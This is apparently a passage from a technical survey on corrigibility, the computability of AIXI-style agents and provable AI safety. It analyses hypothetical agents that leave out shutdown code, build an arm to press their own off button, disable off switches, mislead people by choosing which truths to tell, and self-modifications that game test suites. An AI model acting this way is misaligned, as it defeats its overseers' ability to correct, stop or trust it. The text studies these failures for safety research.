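That belief causes two failures. In the first, the agent is writing software for heavy machinery. Code that lets the machines obey a shutdown command would lower the project's normal value from 10 to 9.99. Without that code, pressing the shutdown button would lead to a disaster worth −1,000 under $U_S$. The compensation $f$ rises to 1,010 and offsets the disaster, so the agent values the project at 10 without the code and 9.99 with it. It leaves the code out, which violates the fourth requirement.

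In the second failure, a coin toss decides whether the agent gets a utility of 10 or 0. If it only watches, its expected utility is 5. It can also build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected normal utility given no press is 10. The agent builds the arm because it also gets 10 in compensation when the arm shuts it down. An agent that could not reach the button might instead do something destructive after bad news, so that people press it.

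Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about counterfactuals might fix the second failure. They consider the first harder to fix, because the compensation that makes the agent indifferent also means it doesn't care whether its machines can stop. Their theorems hold for any finite set of actions and observations, but only in the three-step model.

### The off-switch game

Another approach is to give the agent a reason to want human oversight. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot that wants whatever a particular person wants, but does not know exactly what that is. The robot can act without asking the person, switch itself off, or propose its action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

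Suppose the proposed action has a 70 percent chance of being worth 4 to the person and a 30 percent chance of being worth −6. The person knows which value is correct, but the robot does not.

- If the robot acts at once, it expects $0.7\times4-0.3\times6=1$.
- If it switches itself off, it gets 0.
- If it waits, a rational person allows the action only when it is good, so the robot expects $0.7\times4=2.8$.

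The robot therefore waits. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is rational, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Waiting helps because the person's decision gives the robot information it lacks. If the person pressed the switch at random, waiting would never be better than both of the other options.

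Real people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, waiting is worth $2.8-4.6e$, so the robot waits only if $e$ is below 39 percent. This limit falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | The robot waits only if the person errs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 70 percent | 1.0 | 39 percent |
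| 95 percent | 3.5 | 7.3 percent |
| 99 percent | 3.9 | 1.5 percent |

A robot that is completely certain what a person wants has no reason to defer to that person if they might make a mistake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reaches the same conclusion about robots that are too sure of what an irrational person wants. Sometimes we would want a robot not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off.

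They also derive a formula for the case where the robot's beliefs about the action's value $U$ follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The advantage of waiting over the next best option is

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d\pi^H}{dU}\right]-|\mu|\Pr(C),$$

where $\pi^H(U)$ is the probability that the person allows an action of value $U$, and $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large if the robot is uncertain and the person's choices depend strongly on what the action is worth. The second is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random.

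A designer could make the robot defer more by making it less certain than its evidence justifies, but this would make it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

The larger danger is a robot that is confident and wrong. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent whose programmers mistakenly gave it the goal of producing internal satisfaction in people, but left it uncertain about what produces that satisfaction. It would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would resist attempts to stop it from drugging people. Uncertainty makes an agent defer only on questions that its prior leaves open, so this is another form of the realizability problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

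Private information can make the robot bypass even a perfectly rational person. Suppose a robot wants to install a software update. Only the robot knows whether the update is small or large, only the person knows whether the office is busy, and they cannot talk. All four combinations are equally likely.

| | Quiet day | Busy day |
|---|---|---|
| Small update | 4 | 2 |
| Large update | 2 | −4 |

If the robot always waits, the person stops every update on a busy day, because an update is worth −1 on average. Under this rule, a small update yields an average of 2 if the robot waits and 3 if it does not. The robot therefore installs small updates without asking and asks only about large ones. This raises the average result from 1.5 to 2, and the person would agree to it in advance because they want the same thing as the robot.

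When the robot waits, the person can now infer that the update is large. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that, because waiting conveys information, giving the person more information or the robot less can make the robot less willing to wait. All these results concern a single decision, and none covers an agent that learns over a lifetime in a general environment.

### Incomplete preferences

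The philosopher Elliott Thornley asks whether the problem comes from how theorists usually model preferences. He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In 2024 he proved three theorems about preferences that do not depend on a particular environment. They show that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to influence the button, even when this requires a sacrifice, and that more patient agents will sacrifice more. For example, an agent that earns 1 unit of reward per step while it runs and nothing after shutdown will give up to 9 units to prevent an immediate shutdown if its discount factor is 0.9, and up to 99 if it is 0.99.

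One of these conditions is that preferences are *complete*, meaning that for any two outcomes the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Suppose a factory robot is indifferent between shutting down today after making 5 parts and shutting down tomorrow after making 8. If it is also indifferent between today with 5 parts and tomorrow with 9, then to be consistent it must be indifferent between making 8 parts and making 9. A robot that is always indifferent to when it shuts down must therefore also be indifferent to how many parts it makes.

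Thornley proposes giving the agent *incomplete* preferences. The agent prefers more parts to fewer if the shutdown time is the same, but has no preference between outcomes with different shutdown times. This differs from indifference because slightly improving one of the outcomes does not make the agent prefer it. If the results are uncertain, the agent compares two options separately for each possible shutdown time. It rejects an option that is worse than the other for some shutdown time and better for none.

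Suppose the robot can make one fewer part and use the time to guard its button, which lowers the chance of shutdown today from 50 to 5 percent.

| | Parts if it shuts down today | Parts if it shuts down tomorrow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| leave the button alone | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| guard the button | 4 | 9 | 8.75 |

An ordinary robot guards the button because doing so raises the average number of parts. Thornley's robot leaves the button alone, whatever the probabilities of shutdown on each day, because guarding it would mean one fewer part whichever day the robot shuts down.

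One objection is that other people could exploit such an agent. It might trade "today with 6 parts" for "tomorrow with 8", since it has no preference between them, and then trade that for "today with 5", which leaves it one part worse off by its own standards. The agent can avoid this by never accepting an option that is worse than one it has already turned down, but its choices then depend on its past offers. Critics also suspect that an agent under pressure to avoid such losses would fill in the missing preferences, bringing back the original problem.

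The rule also stops the agent from resisting only if it would have to give something up to resist. If guarding the button yielded one extra part on either day, the robot would guard it. The argument assumes that the agent already has these preferences, so designers would still have to show that training produces them and that they persist in unfamiliar situations.

### Objectives in a strict order

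Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, rewards deference directly and gives it more weight than anything else. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five scores, with weights $\alpha_1>\alpha_2>\dots>\alpha_5$:

1. *Deference*: 1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or for switching itself off.
2. *Switch access*: a penalty for changing whether the off switch works.
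3. *Truthfulness*: 1 if everything the agent tells the person is true, −1 otherwise.
4. *Low impact*: a penalty of up to 1 for changing how well a range of other goals could be achieved.
5. *Task reward*: a number between $-B$ and $B$.

With $B=1$ and weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, an agent that waits gets at least $7-4-3-1=-1$, even if it lies, has the largest possible impact and fails at its task. An agent that acts without approval gets at most $-7+4+1=-2$, so waiting always scores higher. Nayebi uses similar comparisons to prove that in a one-round off-switch game, the optimal agent waits, leaves the switch working, makes only true statements, has minimal impact and then pursues its task.

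Unlike the result of the original off-switch game, this one does not depend on what the person knows or how well they decide, so the agent would defer to the toddler too. Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit are independent. If the person approves everything, a perfectly corrigible agent can do harm every time. The theorem guarantees a benefit only if the person switches the agent off whenever its action looks worse than shutdown.

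Soares and colleagues had argued against penalties of this kind ten years earlier. An agent whose main goal conflicts with its penalties has a reason to look for deception that the penalty's definition misses, and they think designers should not build a system that runs such a search. Nayebi's proof does not rule out such deception. The agent picks the true, low-impact statement that leads the person to the reply with the highest expected task reward. If the task reward is wrong, the agent can mislead the person by choosing which truths to tell.

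Nayebi extends the result to several rounds and to agents that can copy themselves. The copies are corrigible because the design makes them inherit the same five scores. This gives no protection if an attacker rewrites one. The theorem also allows for errors in the learned scores and in the agent's planning, but its conditions are severe. Each safety margin must exceed the largest effect that one choice could have on all later scores. Nayebi concludes that this requires a discount factor $\gamma$ of less than 1/3 at best, and suggests clipping rewards if $\gamma$ is higher.

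The limit is in fact lower. The margin that protects the fourth score is smaller than $\alpha_4$, and the bound on later effects is more than $8\alpha_4\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ because the first three weights are all larger than $\alpha_4$. The margin must exceed this bound, so $\gamma$ must be below 1/9. This puts more than 8/9 of the weight on the current step, so the agent hardly plans ahead.

The bound on failure also grows very quickly with the number of rounds. With $\gamma=0.05$ and ten rounds, it multiplies the errors, measured relative to the safety margins, by about 540 billion. The guarantee of benefit over several rounds is weaker still. It requires an expected task reward of at least $B$, the maximum, in every round, and at that maximum it holds only if the errors are zero.

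## Can any agent with these guarantees be computed?

No computable agent can become optimal in every computable environment. A computer can approximate some of the ideal agents that do, but it cannot compute how close its approximation is. People have run general agents, but these have guarantees for much smaller classes of environments at best.

The impossibility has a short proof. Suppose a program can calculate the probability with which an agent will press each of two buttons. At each step, an environment can run the same program, find a button that the agent will press with probability at most 0.51, and give a reward of 1 for that button and 0 for the other. The agent's expected reward is then at most 0.51 per step, while a policy that always presses the rewarded button earns 1. The gap never falls below 0.49, so the agent is not optimal in the strong, weak or in-mean sense. This extends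 Lattimore and Hutter's argument about computable deterministic agents to agents that randomise.

### Three levels of computability

Incomputable quantities differ in how well a computer can approach them. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* distinguishes these levels:

- A quantity is *computable* if a program can calculate it to any precision we ask for.
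- It is *approximable from below* if a program can produce rising estimates that converge to it. The estimates are never too high, but nobody knows how far they still have to rise.
- It is *computable in the limit* if a program can produce estimates that converge to it but may rise and fall on the way.

Each level includes the one before it. Beyond the limit level, a computer needs an oracle for the *halting problem*, the question of whether a given program ever stops.

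Solomonoff's prior can be approximated from below. A computer can run all programs in parallel and add $2^{-\ell(p)}$ whenever a program $p$ finishes printing the given string. A forecast is harder to approximate because it is a ratio of two such sums, and the ratio can fall as well as rise. Suppose the computer has found two five-bit programs that print the data so far, one continuing with 1 and the other with 0. Its forecast for 1 is 1/2. If it then finds a four-bit program that continues with 0, the forecast drops to 1/4. If it later finds a three-bit program that continues with 1, the forecast rises to 5/8. Leike proves that these forecasts are computable in the limit but not approximable from below.

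### Why ties are hard

The values that AIXI compares are also computable in the limit. If two actions have different values, the estimates eventually show which is better. If the values are equal, the estimates may keep changing order forever. Either action would then be fine, but an agent with a fixed rule for breaking ties has to know there is a tie to apply it.

Leike shows how difficult this can be, using an agent with a specially built list of hypotheses. The agent sees the number of a computer program. Action B gives a reward of 1 forever. Under hypothesis $i$, action A also gives a reward of 1 forever if the program halts on input $i$, and otherwise gives no reward. A is therefore as good as B only if the program halts on every input. An agent that prefers A in a tie has to settle infinitely many questions, each of which may take arbitrarily long, and no computation in the limit can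 do this.

Allowing the agent to choose an action slightly worse than the best one removes the problem. If the program fails only on input 40, and that hypothesis has weight $2^{-41}$, A is worse than B by less than a trillionth. An agent with a tolerance of 0.01 could keep its current choice until another action's estimate is more than 0.005 higher. Once the estimates have nearly settled, it stops switching. A version of AIXI that accepts slightly suboptimal actions is therefore computable in the limit, even if its tolerance shrinks towards zero over time.

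Leike's thesis describes exact AIXI as not computable in the limit, but its theorem ruling out computability in the limit is about the agent with the special hypotheses. For AIXI, Leike proves that one level above computability in the limit is enough to compute it, and that it is not computable for any universal machine. If AIXI were computable, its class would contain an environment that gives reward 0 as long as the agent acts as AIXI does, and reward 1 forever after any other action. AIXI would learn to expect almost no reward from its own policy. But this environment keeps at least its prior weight $w$, so a different action would be worth at least $w$. AIXI would have to choose that action, which is a contradiction.

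For some universal machines, even approximating AIXI to within 1/9 is uncomputable. Leike builds a machine that gives a large weight to a world where the agent is given a program and chooses between two actions. One action gives a reward of 1/2 forever. The other gives a reward of 1 forever if the program halts, but if it doesn't, the rewards eventually stop. Any agent within 1/9 of the optimum has to choose the better action, which requires solving the halting problem.

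### Agents that keep exploring

BayesExp, which explores when it expects to learn enough, has the same difficulty with ties. Leike therefore replaces its exact choices with nearly optimal ones, and proves that the resulting agent is computable in the limit and still weakly optimal in all computable environments, including random ones. This requires a discount function, such as geometric discounting, that lets the tolerance shrink slowly enough for exploration to take up a vanishing share of the agent's time.

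Thompson samplers that learn about one another need a reflective oracle, which lets agents belong to their own class of hypotheses. The first proof that such oracles exist did not show how to construct one, and it was unclear whether they fell anywhere on this scale. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* shows that a suitable oracle is computable in the limit, and so are Thompson samplers that converge to approximate equilibria in any computable game. The hypotheses that *A Model-Free Universal AI* proposes for AIQI use the same kind of oracle, so AIQI is on this level too.

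| Agent | Level of the exact agent | Level with a tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| agent that knows its computable environment | in the limit | computable |
| AIXI | one above the limit | in the limit |
| BayesExp | one above the limit | in the limit |
| Thompson sampling with a suitable reflective oracle | in the limit | in the limit |

A program for an agent on the limit level can be interrupted at any time to give a preliminary answer. But if the designer fixes in advance how long it may compute before each action, the result is a computable agent, and it fails in some environment with two buttons.

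### Hypotheses that stop making predictions

AIXI's class includes programs that eventually stop producing output, because no algorithm can identify and remove them all. Hutter's original definition of value counted only rewards in histories that continue forever. Leike shows that this can make the agent choose a tiny reward followed by no further reward, forever, over a reward of 1 followed by the end of the world. The definition also moves the agent one level up the scale of incomputability. Leike's results use a definition that counts every reward received.

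*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI from rewards to general utility functions and compares two interpretations of a hypothesis that stops making predictions. The stop may mean that the agent dies, or only that the hypothesis leaves what comes next unspecified. Under the second interpretation, the agent assumes the worst possible continuation.

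In their example, a safe action gives a reward of 1 at every step, and a risky action gives 2 but has a 50 percent chance each time of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always choosing the safe action has a value of 1. If stopping means death, always choosing the risky action has a value of 2/3, so the agent chooses the safe action. If stopping means ignorance, the agent assumes that it will receive the lowest possible reward, here 1, from then on. The risky policy then has a value of 4/3, so the agent chooses the risky action.

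Wyeth and Hutter prove that on the ignorance reading, the value is approximable from below if the environment and the utility function both are, and the utility function is continuous. On the death reading, this can fail if rewards may be negative. The result does not make AIXI easier to approximate, because the value usually stops being approximable from below once the agent updates on experience.

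### AIXItl

Hutter also designed a computable relative of AIXI, called AIXItl. The designer sets a maximum program length of $l$ bits, a maximum computing time $t$ per decision, and a maximum proof length. Each candidate program outputs an action together with an estimate of the value it will achieve under AIXI's mixture. AIXItl then works as follows:

1. It searches all proofs up to the maximum length for proofs that a particular program never overestimates its own value.
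2. It keeps the programs of at most $l$ bits for which it has found such a proof.
3. Before each action, it runs every remaining program for at most time $t$.
4. It takes the action that comes with the highest estimate.

The guarantee is that, at any step, no program within these limits has a short enough proof justifying a higher value. Programs without such a proof are excluded, however well they would perform. Wyeth and Hutter note that whether AIXItl converges to AIXI as the limits grow depends on the strength of the proof system. Value is also measured under the prior, so AIXItl is no better protected than AIXI against a dogmatic prior or against stopping exploration too early.

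The computing time per decision is of order $2^l\,t$. If each program gets one millisecond, this amounts to:

| Maximum program length $l$ | Time per decision |
|---|---|
| 20 bits | 17 minutes |
| 40 bits | 35 years |
| 60 bits | 37 million years |
| 100 bits | $4\times10^{19}$ years |

Forty bits can store five characters of text. AIXItl also searches for proofs once at the start, and the time this takes also grows exponentially with the maximum proof length.

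### Context trees

A practical agent needs a much smaller class of hypotheses. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) describes one such agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, built by Joel Veness and colleagues. It encodes its experience as bits and predicts each new bit with *context trees*. One tree might use only the previous bit, while another also uses the bit before that if the previous bit was 1. The agent counts how often 0 and 1 have followed each context. If three 1s and one 0 have followed a context, the agent gives the next bit a probability of $(3+\tfrac12)/(4+1)=0.7$ of being 1.

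The agent averages over all trees up to a maximum depth $D$. There are 458,330 trees of depth 5 or less, and for depth 32 the number of trees has about 760 million digits. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) computes the average exactly with a recursion. For a context $n$ that can still be extended, the probability of the bits seen there is

$$P^{n}=\tfrac12\,P^{n}_{\text{count}}+\tfrac12\,P^{n0}P^{n1}.$$

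The first term applies when looking further back does not help. The second splits the context by one more past bit. A new bit changes only the nodes on one path through the tree, and at depth 32 that path has 33 nodes. The recursion gives larger trees less prior weight, as Solomonoff's prior does with longer programs.

The result is a Bayesian mixture, so dominance applies if a tree within the maximum depth describes the true environment. Suppose the true tree distinguishes 16 contexts by the last four bits, and the maximum depth is greater than four. After a million predicted bits, the total squared error averages at most about 121, or 0.00012 per bit. Unlike Solomonoff's bound, this one grows with the number of bits, because the agent also has to estimate a probability for each context, but the growth is only logarithmic.

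MC-AIXI-CTW chooses actions using *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates a sample of possible futures, concentrating on the promising ones. With enough simulations, its estimates approach those of an exact planner with the same horizon. By Hutter's self-optimizing theorem, an exact planner would be optimal in the long run in ergodic MDPs, but only if its horizon grew without limit. The agent looks between 2 and 12 steps ahead in the games below.

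One of these games is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random. The best strategy is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, then play paper. With 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, this strategy averages 0.25 points per round, while an agent that ignores the pattern averages zero. The agent must plan ahead because it has to accept a loss to set up a guaranteed win. Given enough computing time, MC-AIXI-CTW can learn to play optimally here, as well as in a simplified poker game and on a small grid.

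### Experiments with a computable AIQI

In the experiments of *A Model-Free Universal AI*, AIQI outperformed the planning agent MC-AIXI-CTW given the same computing time. The tested AIQI also uses context trees, but to predict its own returns, and it decides much faster because it doesn't simulate futures. Each agent ran eight times on each of the three games, AIQI for 100,000 steps and MC-AIXI-CTW for 10,000. The comparison somewhat favours AIQI, because MC-AIXI-CTW's simulations were cut to 40 per decision on the grid to keep the running time manageable.

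These runs are well outside the scope of AIQI's optimality theorem. In two of the games, the agent distinguished only nine levels of return. With so few levels, the smallest tolerance the theorem allows is above 1, and every policy meets that tolerance. Context trees also cannot generally satisfy the grain-of-truth condition, because AIQI's returns depend on counts from its whole history, and a tree of fixed depth cannot describe that dependence.

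### Trained networks as universal predictors

Large language models also learn to predict sequences, so one might regard them as approximations of Solomonoff's predictor. In pretraining, the penalty for each prediction is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the symbol that comes next. The average penalty is lowest when the network's predictions equal the true probabilities. If the data come from many sources, the best predictions are those of a Bayesian mixture over the sources.

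For example, suppose each training sequence comes from a coin that shows heads with probability either 0.2 or 0.8, with both kinds equally common. If the first three flips are heads, then by Bayes' rule the coin is 64 times as likely to be the 0.8 kind, and the next flip has a 0.79 probability of heads. A network with the lowest possible loss must give the same forecast, even though nobody programmed Bayes' rule into it.

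Genewein and colleagues describe pretraining on internet-scale data as a resource-bounded approximation of universal compression that improves with scale. They add that Self-AIXI and AIQI use prediction for most of what AIXI does by planning. A general agent might therefore consist of a very good predictor and some explicit search. They consider this some support for the view that current methods could achieve a great deal, but call the arguments "neither complete nor conclusive".

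The argument shows what a network with the lowest possible loss would do, but nobody has proved that training a large network reaches that loss. Internet text also does not come from randomly chosen programs, so the network learns to give more weight to sources that are common in the text, which need not be the simplest. Li and Teng's bounds would apply to a network close enough to Solomonoff's mixture, but nobody can measure exactly how close a network is, because the mixture is incomputable.

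No fixed network can match Solomonoff's guarantee for every computable sequence. A program can run the network and always output the bit to which the network assigns the lower probability. The network is then wrong at every step, while Solomonoff's predictor makes only a finite number of mistakes. That number may be enormous, because the program has to contain the network. For a network with a trillion 16-bit parameters, the bound on Solomonoff's mistakes is about 16 trillion, so we can learn little from this argument about how well the network predicts ordinary text.

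The gap is wider for agents. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far models trained with reinforcement learning, or the software that lets them act as agents, carry out the planning the theory requires. They also report that current models have trouble with continual learning and very long contexts, whereas AIXI and related agents update on their entire history at every step.

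## Can a particular AI system be proved safe?

People can prove a particular AI system safe if they can define "safe" exactly and the system is either simple enough or designed with a proof in mind. No procedure can decide for every program whether it is safe, but this does not rule out a proof about one program. By late 2026 nobody had published such a proof for a large trained model in open-ended use.

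### Why no procedure works for all programs

In 1953 the logician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can decide any non-trivial question about the behaviour of programs. A question is non-trivial if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. Behaviour means which outputs a program gives for which inputs, so the theorem does not cover questions about a program's text. A computer can easily check whether a program has fewer than 100 lines, but it cannot check, for every program, whether the program will ever output a particular command.

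The proof turns a safety checker into a solver for the halting problem. Suppose the checker works for every program, and a program that runs forever without output counts as safe. Take any program $M$ and some unsafe program $B$. Then write a program that runs $M$ with its output suppressed and, if $M$ halts, behaves like $B$. This program is unsafe if $M$ halts and safe if it does not, so running the checker on it would determine whether $M$ halts. No program can determine this for every $M$, so no such checker exists. If running forever counts as unsafe instead, the same argument works with a safe program in place of $B$.

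In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to AI systems that propose changes to themselves. An automated gate, such as a test suite or a reward model, approves or rejects each change. For any gate that always reaches a verdict, they construct a candidate change that runs the gate on its own code, then fails at its task if the gate approves it and succeeds if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way. A gate that only has to pick one improvement from a list of proposals can fail in the same way. Letting the gate make random choices does not help, because if it erred at most a third of the time, a computer could simulate all its possible coin flips and turn it into a gate that never errs.

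These theorems rule out a gate that approves all real improvements and nothing else. A gate can still avoid approving bad changes by rejecting everything. Approving only changes with a valid proof of improvement is just as reliable and far more useful, although it means rejecting good changes that nobody has managed to prove are improvements.

### How far the impossibility claims reach

Several recent papers draw stronger conclusions. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no system can be both truly general and verifiably safe over time. He accepts that an algorithm can check any one fixed, finite system, though the check may take an impractical amount of computing. Melo and colleagues proposed in 2025 to avoid undecidability by building only AI systems that are certain to halt. In reply, he cites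 Boris Trakhtenbrot's theorem that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary statement holds in every finite structure. He concludes that no algorithm can certify arbitrary safety claims across all possible finite hardware. But a developer only needs to prove a particular claim about a particular design.

Gumbau Mezquita also proves that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the program will remain safe after its next change to itself. He concludes that lasting safety can be certified only for systems that have stopped changing what they compute. This does not follow, because some systems that never stop changing can be proved safe. Suppose a system starts at version 1, and each version $n$ answers every question with the number $n$ and then replaces itself with version $n+1$. If "safe" means never giving a negative answer, a one-line induction proves that every version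 is safe, even though no two versions compute the same function.

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) uses an argument like Rice's to conclude that no computable procedure can certify exactly which agents are AGIs, even if the agent runs the procedure on itself. But the paper's definition of AGI limits computing time, so if the set of tasks is also finite, an examiner can run the agent on every task until its time is up and count the successes. The result therefore holds only if the set of tasks is open-ended. Majumdar argues more convincingly that "general" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks, how often each occurs and what resources the agent may use.

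*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes claims about difficulty rather than undecidability. It argues that the fraction of possible policies that are safe is zero, and that checking a policy is coNP-complete, so every known method takes exponentially long in the worst case. Neither claim rules out building a safe policy. For example, about $10^{315{,}653}$ functions turn two 8-bit numbers into a 16-bit number, and only one of them multiplies correctly. Engineers still build circuits for that one, and a computer can check all 65,536 pairs of inputs in an instant.

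Yao's more serious argument concerns specification. Developers use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules for good behaviour, but to teach a system every safety rule, they would need examples that cover that same list. This is a problem for rules such as "avoid harm", but not for rules that people can write down.

For such rules, designers can often avoid analysing the unpredictable part of a system. Suppose an AI of any kind chooses a vehicle's speed, and a short program passes on that speed or 30 km/h, whichever is lower. If the AI gives no answer within a tenth of a second, the program sends 0. The proof that the command never exceeds 30 km/h takes one line, even if nobody can predict what the AI will choose.

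### A machine that proves its own improvements

An AI system that rewrites itself needs a new proof for each version, and it might produce those proofs itself. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a general problem solver that works this way. The solver starts with an ordinary policy for acting in the world, a program that searches for proofs, and axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, its utility function, and whatever its designers know about the environment.

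The machine searches for a rewrite of its own code and a proof that making the rewrite now yields higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is. As soon as it finds both, it makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber shows that the machine passes over a small gain if further search would lead to a larger one. Suppose a rewrite available now would bring its total future reward to 120, but further search would find another that brings the total to 140, after subtracting any reward lost to the search. Keeping the current code for now is then worth 140, so the statement the machine must prove before making the first rewrite is false, and a machine with true axioms cannot prove it. Each rewrite the machine makes is therefore the best available, given its resources and initial search method.

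This optimality is relative to the axioms. The machine ignores every improvement that it cannot prove useful, and Schmidhuber notes that some environments and utility functions make such proofs impossible. A proof also ensures only higher expected utility, so if the designers chose the wrong utility function, the machine becomes better at pursuing the wrong goal.

Nobody has built a full Gödel machine, and the practical systems it inspired use tests instead of proofs. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a system that keeps a growing archive of agents, lets them modify their own code, and scores the modified agents on tasks. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found that an agent's score on coding benchmarks does not always reflect its potential for further self-improvement.

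If the tests have a fixed length and the list of proposals is finite, a gate can run every proposal and compute its test score exactly. But Moser and colleagues construct a series of changes that each raise the test score and lower the true score. For example, an hour-long test cannot detect a fault that first appears on the second day, so each new version could gain a point on the test and add another such fault.

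### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

Proving safety raises a separate difficulty when a system must trust a successor that will make further decisions. An agent's design has the *tiling* property if it gives the agent no reason to abandon that design later. *Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses how agents can trust their successors and credits the problem to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013).

Suppose an agent acts only if it can prove from its axioms $T$ that the action is safe, and it is to build a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. The agent cannot foresee the successor's actions, so it needs to prove in general that any action the successor proves safe is safe. If $\Box P$ means "$T$ proves $P$", the agent needs to prove $\Box P \to P$, where $P$ states that a given action is safe.

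In 1955 Martin Löb proved that if $T$ proves $\Box P \to P$, then $T$ already proves $P$. The derivation uses three facts about any reasonably strong set of axioms:

- if $T$ proves $P$, it also proves $\Box P$;
- $T$ proves $\Box(P\to Q)\to(\Box P\to\Box Q)$;
- $T$ proves $\Box P\to\Box\Box P$.

It also uses a self-referential sentence $L$, which $T$ proves equivalent to $\Box L\to P$. $L$ means "if this sentence is provable, then $P$". Assume that $T$ proves $\Box P\to P$.

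1. $T$ proves $L\to(\Box L\to P)$. By the first two facts, it also proves $\Box L\to(\Box\Box L\to\Box P)$.
2. $T$ proves $\Box L\to\Box\Box L$, so it proves $\Box L\to\Box P$.
3. Together with the assumption, this yields a proof of $\Box L\to P$.
4. But $\Box L\to P$ is equivalent to $L$, so $T$ proves $L$, and therefore also $\Box L$. From $\Box L$ and step 3, it proves $P$.

So the agent can prove that it should trust its successor's proof that an action is safe only if it can already prove the action safe itself. This defeats the purpose of a successor that can find proofs the agent cannot. If the agent could prove that it should trust such proofs for all actions, it could also prove that a catastrophic action is safe. A Gödel machine has the same problem when the value of a rewrite depends on the new version's proofs being correct. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows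 that standard logics of knowledge and belief also have this problem, and presents two weaker logics that avoid it.

### Partial ways round the obstacle

An agent can trust a successor with weaker axioms, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is sound. But each generation then has less deductive power than the last. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) reports two ways to construct an endless sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. It also suggests letting a successor think but not act, or limiting which parts of its own code an agent may rewrite.

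*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) weakens what the agent has to prove. The agent shows that a safety proof will exist in the future, rather than proving safety directly, and can do this without the step from "provable" to "true" that Löb's theorem blocks. People outside the system still have to take that step, by deciding that they trust the axioms.

Agents that reason with probabilities face looser limits on trusting themselves. *Logical Induction* (2016) presents a computable algorithm that assigns probabilities to all statements in a formal language and improves them over time. The algorithm treats these probabilities as market prices and sets them so that, roughly, no quickly computable trading strategy with limited risk can make unlimited profits. It learns accurate beliefs about its own beliefs. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017)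 describes how it also comes to trust its future beliefs, though this trust is weaker than proof and requires that it consult them only with limited precision. If it learns that it will later give a statement a probability of at least about 0.9, it comes to give the statement roughly that probability now.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches tiling theorems for agents that maximise expected utility. These agents use *updateless decision theory*, under which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation. If outcomes depend only on an agent's outward behaviour, an agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself. For every policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it and so has the same utility.

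Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this theorem, because an agent that settles everything in one computation never has to trust a later decision. Extending the theorem to an agent that decides one step at a time requires a further assumption, that the agent's separate choices are well coordinated. In their example, an agent chooses a red or a green button twice and forgets its first choice. It wins \$10 for green both times, \$5 for red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it gives a probability below one third to its other choice being green, it chooses red, and it would gain by rewriting itself to choose green both times. The coordination assumption rules out such cases, and Demski and colleagues themselves call it "bold and unjustifiable".

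### Guaranteed safe AI

Most safety proofs have to refer to the world outside the computer. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) therefore proposes combining a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier's guarantee can be a proof or an upper bound on the probability that the system violates the specification.

For example, suppose an AI steers a warehouse robot at up to 2 metres per second.

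- World model: the brakes slow the robot by at least 2 metres per second every second, people walk at no more than 2 metres per second, and the sensors detect everyone within 3 metres.
- Specification: the robot never touches a person while it is moving.
- Verifier: a proof checker.

A separate controller starts braking the robot when anyone comes within 3 metres. The robot stops within one second and travels at most 1 metre, and the person walks at most 2 metres in that time, so they cannot meet while the robot is moving, whatever route the AI has chosen.

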